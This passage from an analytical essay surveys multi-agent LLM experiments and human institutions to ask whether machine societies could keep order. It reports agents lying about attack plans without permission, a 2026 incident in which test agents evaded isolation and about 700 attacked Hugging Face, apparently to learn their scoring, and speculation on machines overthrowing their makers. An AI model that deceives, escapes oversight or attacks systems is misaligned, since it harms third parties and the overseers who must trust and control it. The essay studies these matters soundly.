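| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 |
| Eight others | None |

With so few runs, GPT-4o's true success rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 75%. The difference between the best models and the rest is much clearer, since most of the bottom eight used up the resource in the first month.

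Poor foresight seems to explain more of these failures than greed does. Models that were better at working out a sustainable catch in separate tests also kept the resource going for longer. When Piatti and colleagues told the agents how much each could take before the stock would shrink, the average run lasted four months longer. Discussion also helped, as removing it increased overuse by 22% among the four most successful models.

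*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) points out that all five agents in a run use the same model. Copies of one model can therefore ruin something they all depend on when each has its own catch to look after.

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether an established group could cope with a selfish newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents shared the lake for three months before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The success rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one run the group persuaded the newcomer to take less. Persuasion was the group's only option, because the game gave it no way to fine or expel anyone.

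### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents those powers. Five agents again share a lake for 12 rounds, but each now needs seven units of fish a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. Any agent can propose a law, written as a short computer program. The simulation tests the law on a copy of the game, shows the agents a preview, and enacts it if a majority votes for it. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, redistribute savings or expel a member.

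Rehm used eight newer models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Even without laws, 72.5% of the runs on a well-stocked lake reached the last round with at least one agent left. The 13 models in the GovSim table had an average success rate of about 13%. The comparison is rough because Rehm used only the fishery, which was the version of GovSim in which models had done best, and GovSim's agents could not starve. Even so, newer models seem much better at keeping fish in the lake.

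Laws helped less than one might expect. The table shows how often a group completed all 12 rounds without any agent starving, in 40 runs of each kind. Five agents need 35 units a round.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Even the improvement on the plentiful lake may be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

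The smallest lake could still feed exactly four agents, so expelling one in time might have saved the others. The agents drafted 118 laws for that lake whose previews named members to expel, but 91 would have removed two or more at once, and only one of those passed. Most agents did not vote for their own removal, and most of those who would have stayed also voted against the expulsions.

Letting the models reason at length before they acted raised the success rate on the smallest lake to 27.5%, and all 11 successful groups had expelled members. Starting the group with 100 units in a common treasury raised the rate by the same amount, but 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Allowing one agent to make laws alone raised the rate only to 15%, which could be due to chance.

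The wording of a proposal also affected the vote. In a separate test, Rehm presented the same expulsion law in different forms. It won 8% of votes when the preview named the victim and 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of the voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the expulsion when they explained their votes, so misunderstanding does not fully explain the result. A society whose members vote like this might agree to a dangerous rule because its victims are not yet known.

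The simulation also enforces any law the agents pass, which solves the hardest part of Hobbes's problem for them. An expelled agent cannot refuse to leave or come back with allies. Machines without a common power would have to enforce their laws themselves. Rehm's results are therefore better evidence about whether agents can agree on rules than about whether they would keep them.

### Leaders, punishment and authority

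In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested a weaker kind of government by adding elections to GovSim. Four candidates, instructed to play characters ranging from altruistic to competitive, each propose a plan for the resource. The other agents vote, and the winner's plan guides the group for that round. Everyone still decides privately how much to take, so the leader can only persuade them to follow the plan.

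Elected leadership increased the groups' welfare by 55.4% and their survival time by 128.6%, on average, across several of the better models. The voters mostly chose candidates who wanted to maximise the whole group's reward. This is encouraging because only the leader saw the true catches, and it could lie about them in its report, although rivals might expose the lie later.

However, Faulkner and colleagues describe an earlier study in which less altruistic leaders were better at keeping a colony alive in a game called Port of Mars. The study's researchers suspected that selfish leaders were better at making others contribute their share.

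In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let agents punish one another, at some loss to the punisher. Agents also learn how well others are doing, and they propose and vote on a shared rule each round. Unlike in GovSim, nobody tells them how their actions affect their results, so they have to work it out. To check the design, the researchers first ran it with simple programs in place of language models, and cooperation faded once they switched punishment off. With language models, punishment and learning from others could produce cooperation, although some models sustained it better than others.

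Agents can also acquire influence without being elected. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 18 agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3 lived in a simulated village for 30 rounds. They soon settled into specialised jobs. Some gained authority, which the researchers measured by how often others adopted their proposals. The agents that made the most proposals had the most authority, while wealth and general talkativeness made no clear difference.

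That result may partly reflect how it was measured, since an agent that makes more proposals gives others more to adopt. The designers also built in a good deal of order. Twelve of the agents belonged to two families, each community automatically pooled what it produced, and no agent could take anything by force. Within those limits the agents organised themselves, largely along family lines. When agents had equal skills, only about 7% of proposals went from one family to the other, compared with 34% within families.

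### Groups of hundreds

Five agents can keep track of one another, but a machine society might have millions of members. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies in advance. They told the models to look after either the group's interests or their own. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The researchers could run these programs against one another in groups of up to 256.

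One of their three games shows why size matters. Each player has one unit, which it can keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone. If *c* of the *n* players contribute, the payoffs in each round are

$$\frac{2c}{n} \ \text{ to a contributor, and } \ \frac{2c}{n} + 1 \ \text{ to a player that keeps its unit.}$$

In the first game, everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But in a group of *n* players, a contributor gets back only 2/*n* of its own unit, which is half in a group of four and about 3% in a group of 64. In the second game, at least half the players must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, the players share a resource that they can permanently destroy.

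Willis and colleagues then imagined a population of 512 people who each use an AI agent and tend to copy the choices of those whose agents do better. They measured welfare after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0% (the worst possible result for the whole group) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
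| Sharing a resource | 91% | 15% |

In the larger groups, between 81% and 91% of the users ended up with a selfish strategy. In the resource game, groups of 64 Gemini strategies achieved only half the possible welfare even when all of them were instructed to put the group first.

The players in these games could not talk, and they learned only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones. Nobody could therefore build a reputation or punish a particular cheat. The theory of repeated games predicts that cooperation will fail under these conditions, so the results apply most directly to a machine society that cannot identify its members. Willis and colleagues conclude that large groups of agents need institutions such as reputation systems and communication channels.

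A low score also doesn't mean destruction, since each player in the first game keeps its own unit even in the worst outcome. A machine society like that would be poor and uncooperative, but it would still exist.

### Agents that can attack and lie

The agents in these experiments could exhaust their resource but could not fight over it. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents also have armies. Twenty agents, all running on gpt-5-mini, play for up to 40 turns. Each has clean factories, dirty factories and troops. Dirty factories and large armies deplete a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. An agent can attack one neighbour per turn. If eight troops attack five, each side loses five, and the attacker's remaining three can capture up to three factories.

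The researchers also falsely told the agents that they could restore the biosphere. The first set had 96 games, and in half of them the agents' societies could see their neighbours' factories and troops. Visibility nearly tripled the number of attacks, but it also raised the share of the biosphere that remained at the end from 3.5% to 22.6%. Without visibility, 39 of 48 games ended with the biosphere exhausted.

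In later games, the agents could announce whom they planned to attack. The average number of attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per game, and the average survival rate of individual agents fell from 65% to 35%. But the share of games in which everybody lost also fell, from 40% to 7%.

Some agents lied about their plans even when nobody had told them they could. Explicit permission to lie increased bluffing and misdirection much more than it increased attacks on neighbours the agents had promised to spare. When agents could see how truthful each neighbour had been, no game ended with the biosphere exhausted.

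Of the games with announcements, 88% ended with several agents still alive, although on average only 42% of the original biosphere was left. This outcome looks more like Hobbes's armed kings than mutual destruction. However, the game has no weapon that can kill everyone at once, and it ends too soon to show whether the survivors would have kept sharing the world. The results also come from a single model.

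### Open populations and a real attack

Larger groups of agents with more freedom attract more attention than fishing games. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put language-model agents in a simulated town named Smallville, where the agents went about everyday life. Moltbook, an online community of AI agents, is a more recent example. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) acknowledge in *Same Method, Different Task* that groups like these develop conventions, spread ideas and form communities, but they add that such patterns arise easily. The Game of Life, a computer program with four simple rules and no goals, produces shapes that travel across the screen.

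A lively town of agents is therefore weak evidence of social order. A better test would give the agents a reason to break the rules and record whether they did. Gupta and colleagues note that rich settings also make it hard to separate the causes of what happens. On an open network, an observer would need to know which posts the agents produced by themselves and which their owners asked for. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) warn in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that many systems sold as societies of agents may lack real autonomy and sophisticated social interaction.

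One event deserves more weight because it happened outside a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought the main motive was probably to find out how the test scored them.

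Hundreds of agents can evidently coordinate on something their makers do not want, which is relevant to whether makers and machines would fight. It is much less relevant to whether machines could live together. The attack lasted only a few days, and the agents did not have to divide anything scarce or deal with a member that broke an agreement. Wartime allies often cooperate well and fall out afterwards. Although 700 agents took part, the other 500 did not necessarily object to the attack, since they may have been busy with something else.

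### Whether the agents have anything at stake

Downes and colleagues have a more basic objection to treating these groups as societies. They call the agents predictors, "not parties", because a language model learns by predicting text and gains or loses nothing from the events the text describes, such as fishermen ruining their lake. They argue that cooperation is only a problem for someone who could do better by acting against the group.

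They support this with several findings by other researchers. In one study, Llama-3-8B cooperated more before its developers trained it to be a helpful assistant than afterwards, which suggests that it learned to cooperate from human writing. That study covers only one pair of models and one game. Language-model agents also tend to give much the same answers as one another, whereas people vary more. In a well-known experiment on contributions to a common fund, about 30% of the people contributed nothing, whatever the others did.

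Downes and colleagues then ran their own pilot with 540 agents, in groups of four, using three models. The agents drew supplies from a shared store for eight periods. For some of them the supplies had no lasting effect. Others had a reserve that began at 50 and lost 20 each period, and they left the game if it reached zero. To last all eight periods, these agents needed an average of

$$\frac{8 \times 20 - 50}{8} = 13.75 \text{ units per period}$$

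The agents could ask for up to 36 and would always receive what they asked for. Even so, 22% to 32% of them ran out, depending on the model. The researchers suspect that these agents were following a familiar pattern of restraint and overlooking their own survival.

The pilot cannot show that agents without a stake do not cheat, because, as Downes and colleagues admit, every agent received whatever it asked for and what it took had no effect on the others. The agents that ran out are more interesting, since they gave up their place in the game without benefiting anyone else. But they may have miscalculated, as many of GovSim's agents seem to have done.

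Other experiments give the objection mixed support. In Rehm's study, seven of the eight models behaved as interested parties would. They were more willing to pass their own expulsion law if the preview named another agent than if it named them. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for such laws 85% of the time when another agent would be expelled and 3% of the time when it would be expelled itself. Yet on the smallest lake, adding one sentence about duty to the community made agents accept their own removal 91% of the time, while a sentence about self-interest reduced this to 2.5%. People also respond to appeals to duty, but few would change their minds about their own survival so easily.

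The agents in GovSim have nothing to lose, which is a good reason not to treat a successful run as evidence that powerful machines would live in peace. Machines that had fought their makers over survival or resources would have strong goals, and they might cheat where a text predictor would take only its ten tons of fish. But the same objection weakens the failed runs as evidence, because a machine that needed the lake for a million years might take much better care of it than an agent with nothing to lose.

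A machine can also have a stake in an outcome without being able to suffer. Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments require only that a machine pursue a goal and choose actions that serve it. Downes and colleagues accept that a model could in principle do this without further training. They think the best test would be to compare ordinary language models with agents trained on the consequences of their own dealings with others, in games where the players' interests partly conflict. If the trained agents cheated, retaliated and made agreements much as people do, the present experiments would have studied the wrong kind of machine.

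### Borrowed habits and short lives

The agents may have learned what they know, as well as how they behave, from human writing. GovSim's pasture scenario comes from Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons", one of the most famous discussions of shared resources, which was almost certainly in the models' training data. Gupta and colleagues hid the rewards in their experiment partly because an agent that recognises a standard game may repeat the textbook answer without working it out. Machines on another planet would have learned from different makers, or perhaps from no texts at all. If cooperation in these experiments depends on what humans have written about it, those machines may not cooperate.

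The experiments are also short. The longest games described here lasted 40 turns, and most lasted 20 or fewer. Knowing when a game will end can encourage selfishness, as it does in Salib and Goldstein's model. In the pilot by Downes and colleagues, Claude agents whose supplies had no lasting effect took nearly 18 units more in the last period than in the middle of the game, while agents that had to keep a reserve took only six more.

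Short games can also make a society look safer than it is. On Rehm's plentiful lake, 85% of the groups with laws reached the twelfth round with at least one agent left. If the danger stayed the same, about 26% would reach the hundredth round, and the share that reached the thousandth would be

$$0.85^{1000/12} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about one in 760,000. A machine society that faced a steady risk of this size would not last long enough to cross the galaxy.

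The danger may well change over time. A group that has agreed on a safe catch and kept to it for 12 rounds has probably solved the problem that ruins other groups in the first few rounds, so its later risk could be close to zero. But a 12-round game is too short to show whether a group has learned to live safely or has just been lucky so far.

These experiments also leave out recovery. In GovSim, the fish never return once the stock falls below five tons, and the run ends there. A real machine society that ruined one resource might find another, or rebuild with better rules.

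## What human institutions show about lasting order

The longest game with AI agents lasted 40 turns. Human societies have made, broken and replaced rules over about 5,000 years of recorded history, and historians know roughly when many of them began and ended. People differ from machines in ways that limit the comparison, but no other record is long enough to show whether order can last for centuries.

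### A village and its pasture

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for groups that had shared a resource for a long time without dividing it into private plots or letting a government run it. One case in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss Alps. Families there own their gardens and hayfields but share the high meadows where cows graze in summer. In 1483 the villagers signed a document setting up an association to manage the meadows, forests and wasteland.

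The meadows create the same temptation as GovSim's pasture, because each family gains from an extra cow but all of them lose from overgrazing. Under a rule from 1517, no family may send more cows up the mountain than it can feed through the winter. Winter feed comes mostly from a family's own hayfields, so nobody can claim a bigger share of the meadow by buying cows in the spring. When the cows go up, the villagers count them, and an official fines anyone who sends too many. He keeps half the fine, which gives him a reason to look. Outsiders who buy land in the village get no right to the meadows. The cattle owners meet every year to discuss the rules and elect officials.

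Ostrom found that groups like this had few specific rules in common but shared more general features, which she summarised in eight design principles. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested these against 91 later studies. They split three of the principles in two, which gave 11 conditions. For each of 77 cases, they recorded whether each condition was present and whether the group had managed its resource successfully. Many cases lacked information about some conditions, so the totals in the table differ.

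| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear limits to the resource itself | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to what each user puts in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
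| Monitors are users, or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Outside authorities accept the group's right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Several layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success was more common where each condition was present, and the difference was statistically significant for every condition except layers of organisation. In the review, success correlated most strongly with having monitors who answer to the users. Two forests in Nepal illustrate why. In one, the villagers hired two guards, paid them and supervised their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards and the villagers had no say over them, and by the end of the study people were taking too much timber.

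These figures can't prove that the conditions cause success. A study of 95 community-managed forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse shape, probably because villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Researchers who admired Ostrom's theory might also have seen her principles wherever a group was doing well. But the studies that never mentioned the principles supported them slightly more strongly than those that did, which counts against this bias. The harshest critics mostly argued from theory. Some thought Ostrom drew boundaries too rigidly, and pointed to herders in the Sahel who negotiate access to overlapping pastures as they go.

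A bigger problem for the comparison with machines is that these groups lived inside states. In the Taos Valley of New Mexico, farmers share water through irrigation communities called acequias. Cox and colleagues report that some of the acequias' current water-sharing agreements rest on court rulings more than a century old. At Chilika Lake in India, newcomers began to compete with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s, and the dispute led to four people being shot in 1999. The national government stepped in to mediate. Ostrom's cases are good evidence that people can write and enforce their own rules when someone else keeps the wider peace, but a machine society without makers would have to keep that peace itself.

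### When punishment falls on the cooperators

In Hadfield and Weingast's model of law without a ruler, members deter wrongdoing by punishing it together. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) tested how people use such a power. In each round, volunteers in groups of four received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 but earned the group 1.6. If nobody contributed, each player ended the round with 20 tokens, and if everybody contributed everything, each ended with 32. In one version, players could then pay one token to reduce another player's total by three.

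The experimenters ran this experiment with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only those who had contributed little, as theorists would expect. Herrmann and colleagues found that in others people punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some places this cancelled out the benefit of punishment. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* lists students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among those who soon gained the most from the common project. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, a substantial share of students paid to punish people more generous than themselves. The punishers hurt themselves, because they received 0.4 of every token the generous players gave.

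Revenge may explain some antisocial punishment, because a player fined for giving too little can guess that the generous players were responsible. Such punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law. The economist Herbert Gintis linked it to a lack of democracy, noting that six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment rank highly for civil liberties, political rights and press freedom. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China is an exception, with little antisocial punishment but low scores for democracy. The experiment included only 16 groups, mostly of students, so it cannot show whether good laws teach people whom to punish or whether people who already agree about that find it easier to have good laws.

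Either way, the power to punish helped only where people broadly agreed on what deserved punishment. That supports Hadfield and Weingast's view that a society needs a shared way to decide what counts as wrong. It also suggests that giving all members of a machine society the means to punish one another could make it less cooperative, particularly if different makers had built the machines for different purposes.

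### Communes and constitutions

Törbel's rules developed over generations, whereas a machine society might start with rules written in advance. The closest human equivalents are communes, whose founders choose how everyone will live, and written constitutions.

In a study of 200 American communes founded around the nineteenth century, the anthropologist Richard Sosis found that 39% of the religious ones still existed after 20 years, compared with 6% of the secular ones. If the risk was the same every year, a religious commune had about a 4.6% chance of ending in any given year, and a secular one about 13%. To find out why, Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, recorded the constraints and rituals that 83 communes imposed on their members. They were testing the idea that accepting a demanding rule, such as giving up alcohol or contact with outsiders, signals commitment.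 Someone who plans to live off the commune for a year and leave won't think the rule is worth accepting, so those who accept it are probably committed. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but extra demands did not seem to help secular ones.

Bader, Mencken and Parker (2019), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, doubt that religion itself makes communes last. They followed 454 modern American communes and, unlike most earlier studies, allowed for several influences at once. They found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival, which depended instead on how many members a commune had, whether it owned its land and how long it had already lasted. Religion could still help indirectly, for example by attracting more members, and it may have mattered more in the nineteenth century. But a commune that loses its lease may have to close however devoted its members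 are, and it is easy to overlook such ordinary causes when comparing religious communes with secular ones.

The kibbutz is a more successful design. Settlers founded the first one in 1910 near the Sea of Galilee, and members of a traditional kibbutz shared all their income equally. Kibbutzim thrived for much of the twentieth century, and around 2010 Israel still had 268 of them with about 120,000 members. The economist Ran Abramitzky explains in *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* why equal sharing should have made them fail, since members could work less and still receive a full share, and the most skilled could earn more by leaving.

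Kibbutzim lasted partly by making it hard to leave. Members had no private property to take with them, and for a long time they used no cash, so they could not save on their own or inherit from their parents. Kibbutzim also discouraged higher education, because a degree was worth more in the city. They screened newcomers, and gossip and disapproval kept people working. Even so, of 1,577 members in a 1983 census sample, 343 had left by 1995, and the better educated were more likely to go.

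In the 1980s many kibbutzim ran into debt just as skilled workers were finding better opportunities outside. Most then let members keep part of what they earned, and by 2004 only about 15% still shared everything equally. Kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main movements were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to have kept equal sharing. Belief also weakened over the generations, since members born on a kibbutz had not chosen the life as the founders had. In *The Limits of the Commune*, a review of Abramitzky's book, Nye (2020) credits the kibbutzim's early success to the founders' ideology, the special circumstances of Israel's founding and sensible rules about behaviour and entry. Most kibbutzim kept going by giving up the equal sharing that had defined them, which may count as survival or failure depending on what one hoped they would preserve.

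Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions written since 1789 have typically lasted about 19 years. In their account, a constitution lasts longer if it is reasonably easy to amend, if many groups helped write it, and if it is detailed. Groups that helped write a constitution have something to lose if it falls, and detail makes it clear what they have agreed to.

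Omohundro expected an AI to keep its goals unchanged, so a machine might refuse any change to the rules that protect those goals. But if Elkins and his colleagues are right, rules that nobody can change tend to break when circumstances change. A machine society would need rules that its members could revise but that a faction could not quietly rewrite. Human constitutions often require more than a simple majority for an amendment, which slows a faction down without making change impossible.

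The end of a constitution is also much less serious than the end of a country. France has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1791, and the country has survived each change.

### How long states last

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. An empire that had lasted 400 years was as likely to fall in the following year as one founded ten years earlier. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires instead of Arbesman's 41 and got the same result. If the risk is constant, the chance that an empire lasts at least *t* years is

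$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-t/298}$$

where 298 years is the average lifespan in Ciliberti's data. Half of the empires ended within 210 years. The formula gives an empire about a 3.5% chance of lasting a thousand years, so about six of the 168 should have done so. Ciliberti lists five, including the Republic of Venice.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) disagrees about the early years, finding that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then stayed roughly level. The analysis used a database of 324 premodern states, and a second database of 291 societies gave similar results. Washington State University reports that the pattern holds for premodern Europe, early American civilisations and China, where dynasties of the past two thousand years lasted no more than about 300 years. The researchers suggest that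 states weaken because they damage their environment, become more complex and more unequal, and let elites take too much.

Both findings give a roughly constant risk after a state's second century, so they differ only about whether young states are safer. Ciliberti's statistical test can't rule out that they are. He found no significant departure from a constant risk, which doesn't establish that the risk is constant, and he estimated the average lifespan from the same data he was testing, which makes a good fit easier to get. Scheffer's result could partly reflect gaps in the records, since historians are more likely to have missed a state that lasted five years than one that lasted 300, and leaving out short-lived states makes young states look safer than they were.

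States do not become safer with age in either study. Some states must have been sturdier than others, so the fragile ones should have fallen first and the risk among the survivors should have dropped. Since it did not, individual states probably become weaker as they age, or their surroundings become more dangerous.

Droughts and invasions ended many states, but the archaeologist Timothy Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that "often they are just triggers". Whether a drought or invasion brings down a state depends on the state's internal condition. A state may fall with little warning. Ciliberti estimated the size of each empire from the number of modern countries it covered, and found that empires were still close to their average size when they ended. Those that lasted less than three centuries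 typically grew to their largest extent and stayed there until they fell.

If a machine society faced the same constant risk of collapse as Ciliberti's empires, it would have about a 3 in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of lasting 10,000 years, the time a probe at 1% of light speed needs to cover 100 light-years. Launching probes takes much less time, so they could keep travelling after the society fell. The figure also covers only how long one set of rulers and institutions lasts.

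### Collapse without extinction

*States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) explains that Scheffer and colleagues use the end of a state to mean anything from a new ruling elite to the loss of government, writing, shared institutions and much of the population. The end can also be hard to date, since Crusaders captured and divided Constantinople in 1204 and the Turks captured it in 1453. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) describes how the database of 324 states was created and argues that people who study global catastrophe need more information of this kind.

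Whatever the definition, few of these endings killed everyone involved. The city of Rome lost most of its inhabitants but was never empty. The Pueblo farmers of what is now the south-western United States went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, when their population and harvests fell and violence rose. They recovered more slowly each time, but their descendants still live there. Some people did better after a collapse. By one estimate, wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three quarters of the maximum possible, so the empire's fall may not have left ordinary farmers worse off.

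One exception is the Norse settlements in Greenland, which had a few thousand people at most and died out in the fifteenth century after losing regular contact with Europe. Nobody came to help or to resettle the farms. In that respect, a civilisation confined to one planet is more like Greenland than Rome.

Global technology could make future collapses worse. When Rome fell, people in China and Mexico were unaffected, but a modern crisis can spread everywhere, as the 2008 financial crash and Covid-19 did. People can also now build weapons that reach every continent. In a University of Exeter statement, Scheffer warns that modern societies should not expect to be immune to what brought down earlier ones, though according to the same statement some past societies survived crises by reinventing themselves. But trade lets one region feed another after a bad harvest, and thousands of libraries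 hold copies of useful knowledge. A disaster would have to reach eight billion people in very different places to leave no survivors. It is hard to judge from history how likely that is, because no past society had the means to cause it.

Machines might find it harder than people to survive a collapse. A Roman family that lost its government, roads and coins could still grow wheat and raise children. Machines need chips to build replacements, so the loss of a few essential factories could stop the whole society from reproducing, and the survivors would wear out one by one. But a machine can also switch itself off and wait, which a starving person can't do, and a society that expected trouble might store spare parts and a small automatic factory. Whether a collapse among machines would be temporary depends a good deal on how much industry they need to build another machine.

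Some societies lose interest in what they were doing without collapsing or dying out. Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, uses this to explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations. He notes that human societies have changed character within a few thousand years, and that nobody knows whether any could stay stable for a thousand to a million years. A civilisation might therefore stop expanding, and its colonies might not share its ambitions.

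Gros writes equations for a population of civilisations that switch between expanding and stagnating. Let *g* be the yearly rate at which an expanding civilisation founds new ones, less the rate at which expanding ones die out. Let *c* be the rate at which expanding civilisations stop, *r* the rate at which stagnant ones start again and *d* the rate at which stagnant ones die out. It follows from his equations that the population avoids growing without limit only if

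$$c > g\left(1 + \frac{r}{d}\right)$$

Suppose that an expanding civilisation founds a new one every 5,000 years and loses interest in expanding after 3,000 years on average. Civilisations then fail to fill the galaxy only if stagnant ones die out at least one and a half times as often as they start expanding again. If they hardly ever died, even rare revivals would eventually fill the galaxy. Gros's explanation therefore works only if stagnant civilisations die fairly often or stay stagnant for good, and human history offers little support for either. China, for example, gave up its great ocean voyages in 1433 but now sends spacecraft to the far side of the Moon.

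### The Mamluks

In 1250, soldiers whom Sultan al-Salih Ayyub of Egypt had bought and trained took the country from his family. They were called *mamluks*, from the Arabic word for "owned". Al-Salih bought them as boys, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, had them converted to Islam and trained as cavalry, then freed them to serve in his army. They had no relatives in Egypt and owed their careers to him, so he had good reason to expect loyalty.

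In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded Egypt, and the sultan died during the invasion. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death, and the Mamluks played a leading part in defeating the French. The sultan's son Turanshah then arrived and began giving important posts to his own followers. In May 1250 the Mamluks killed him.

The bargaining model explains this fairly well. The Mamluks were strong but expected to become weaker as Turanshah replaced them. He could have promised to respect their position, but they could not have held him to it once he had his own army. The commitment problem harmed the side that people usually imagine as the victim, because here the created force attacked before it lost its advantage.

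Turanshah's family lost Egypt for good, but Egypt went on much as before. Farmers grew wheat, judges applied Islamic law, merchants traded spices, and taxes went to different soldiers. In 1260 the Mamluks defeated a Mongol army at Ayn Jalut in Palestine. Within weeks, rival officers murdered the sultan who had won the battle. Nearly 50 sultans ruled before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, with an average reign of less than six years. Yet the Mamluk state survived for 267 years, not far short of the average for Ciliberti's empires, so violent competition among rulers was compatible with a fairly durable order beneath them.

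The Mamluk case gives some reason to hope that makers would survive defeat by their machines, but the Mamluks depended on other people. They were a small army in a country of several million and lived on what Egyptian farmers grew, so destroying the society would have left them hungry. They also needed other people to make more Mamluks, since sons did not normally inherit their fathers' places and the sultans kept buying boys from abroad. Machines that could run their own power stations and build their own successors would not depend on anyone in this way. The case is therefore a much better guide to the period when machines still need their makers than to the period afterwards.

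We also can't tell from one case how such conflicts usually end, because rulers have sometimes beaten the force they created. Turkish guards killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil in Iraq in 861, but his dynasty kept the throne, often with little power. The Ottoman sultans had their own force of slave soldiers, the janissaries, who deposed several of them. In 1826, after sultans had lived in fear of the janissaries for centuries, Mahmud II turned his artillery on their barracks and abolished the corps.

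### What carries over to machines

Human order depends on facts about people that may not hold for machines. The table gives a rough judgement of how people and machines compare on six of these facts.

| Feature | Among people | Among machines |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Every ruler dies | A ruler might last indefinitely |
| Kinship | Families cooperate, sometimes against outsiders | Copies might do the same, more strongly |
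| Reputation | Faces and names are hard to change | Identities may be easy to change |
| Option to leave | People can usually move somewhere else | Leaving may mean going to another star |
| Equality of strength | No person can defeat everybody | One machine might |
| Copying | Impossible | Cheap and fast |

Death limits how much damage a bad ruler can do, and people sometimes put up with a tyrant because they expect to outlive him. A machine that held power might never have to give it up. But death also removes founders who believed in the rules. The grandchildren of the first kibbutz members cared less about equality than the founders had. Machines that had agreed to an arrangement could still be defending it a thousand years later.

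Kinship can hold a small society together but divide a larger one. *Why Europe* describes an argument that the medieval Church weakened Europe's extended families by forbidding marriage between relatives, which made it easier for people to form self-governing towns whose rules applied across family lines. A machine society of many sets of copies might need something similar. But separating people from their relatives is not enough. Among the Mamluks, men bought and trained by the same master tended to stick together, and rivalry between these groups caused much of the fighting.

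A villager in Törbel who sent too many cows to the shared pasture would have to live with his reputation among the same neighbours for the rest of his life. Machines with permanent identities could have reputations at least as reliable as his, since their records need not fade or depend on gossip. Without permanent identities, the strongest result in Cox's review would be hard to reproduce, because monitors can answer to the users only if everyone knows who the users are.

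Kibbutz members who disliked the rules were free to leave for Tel Aviv, so disagreements seldom had to end in a fight, but the kibbutz lost some of its best workers. On a crowded planet, machines that could not agree might have nowhere to go except space. If a society let its dissidents leave, it would gain peace at home and start spreading between the stars, which would count against the silence claim. If it stopped them, its quarrels would stay on one planet, where a war could still destroy everything.

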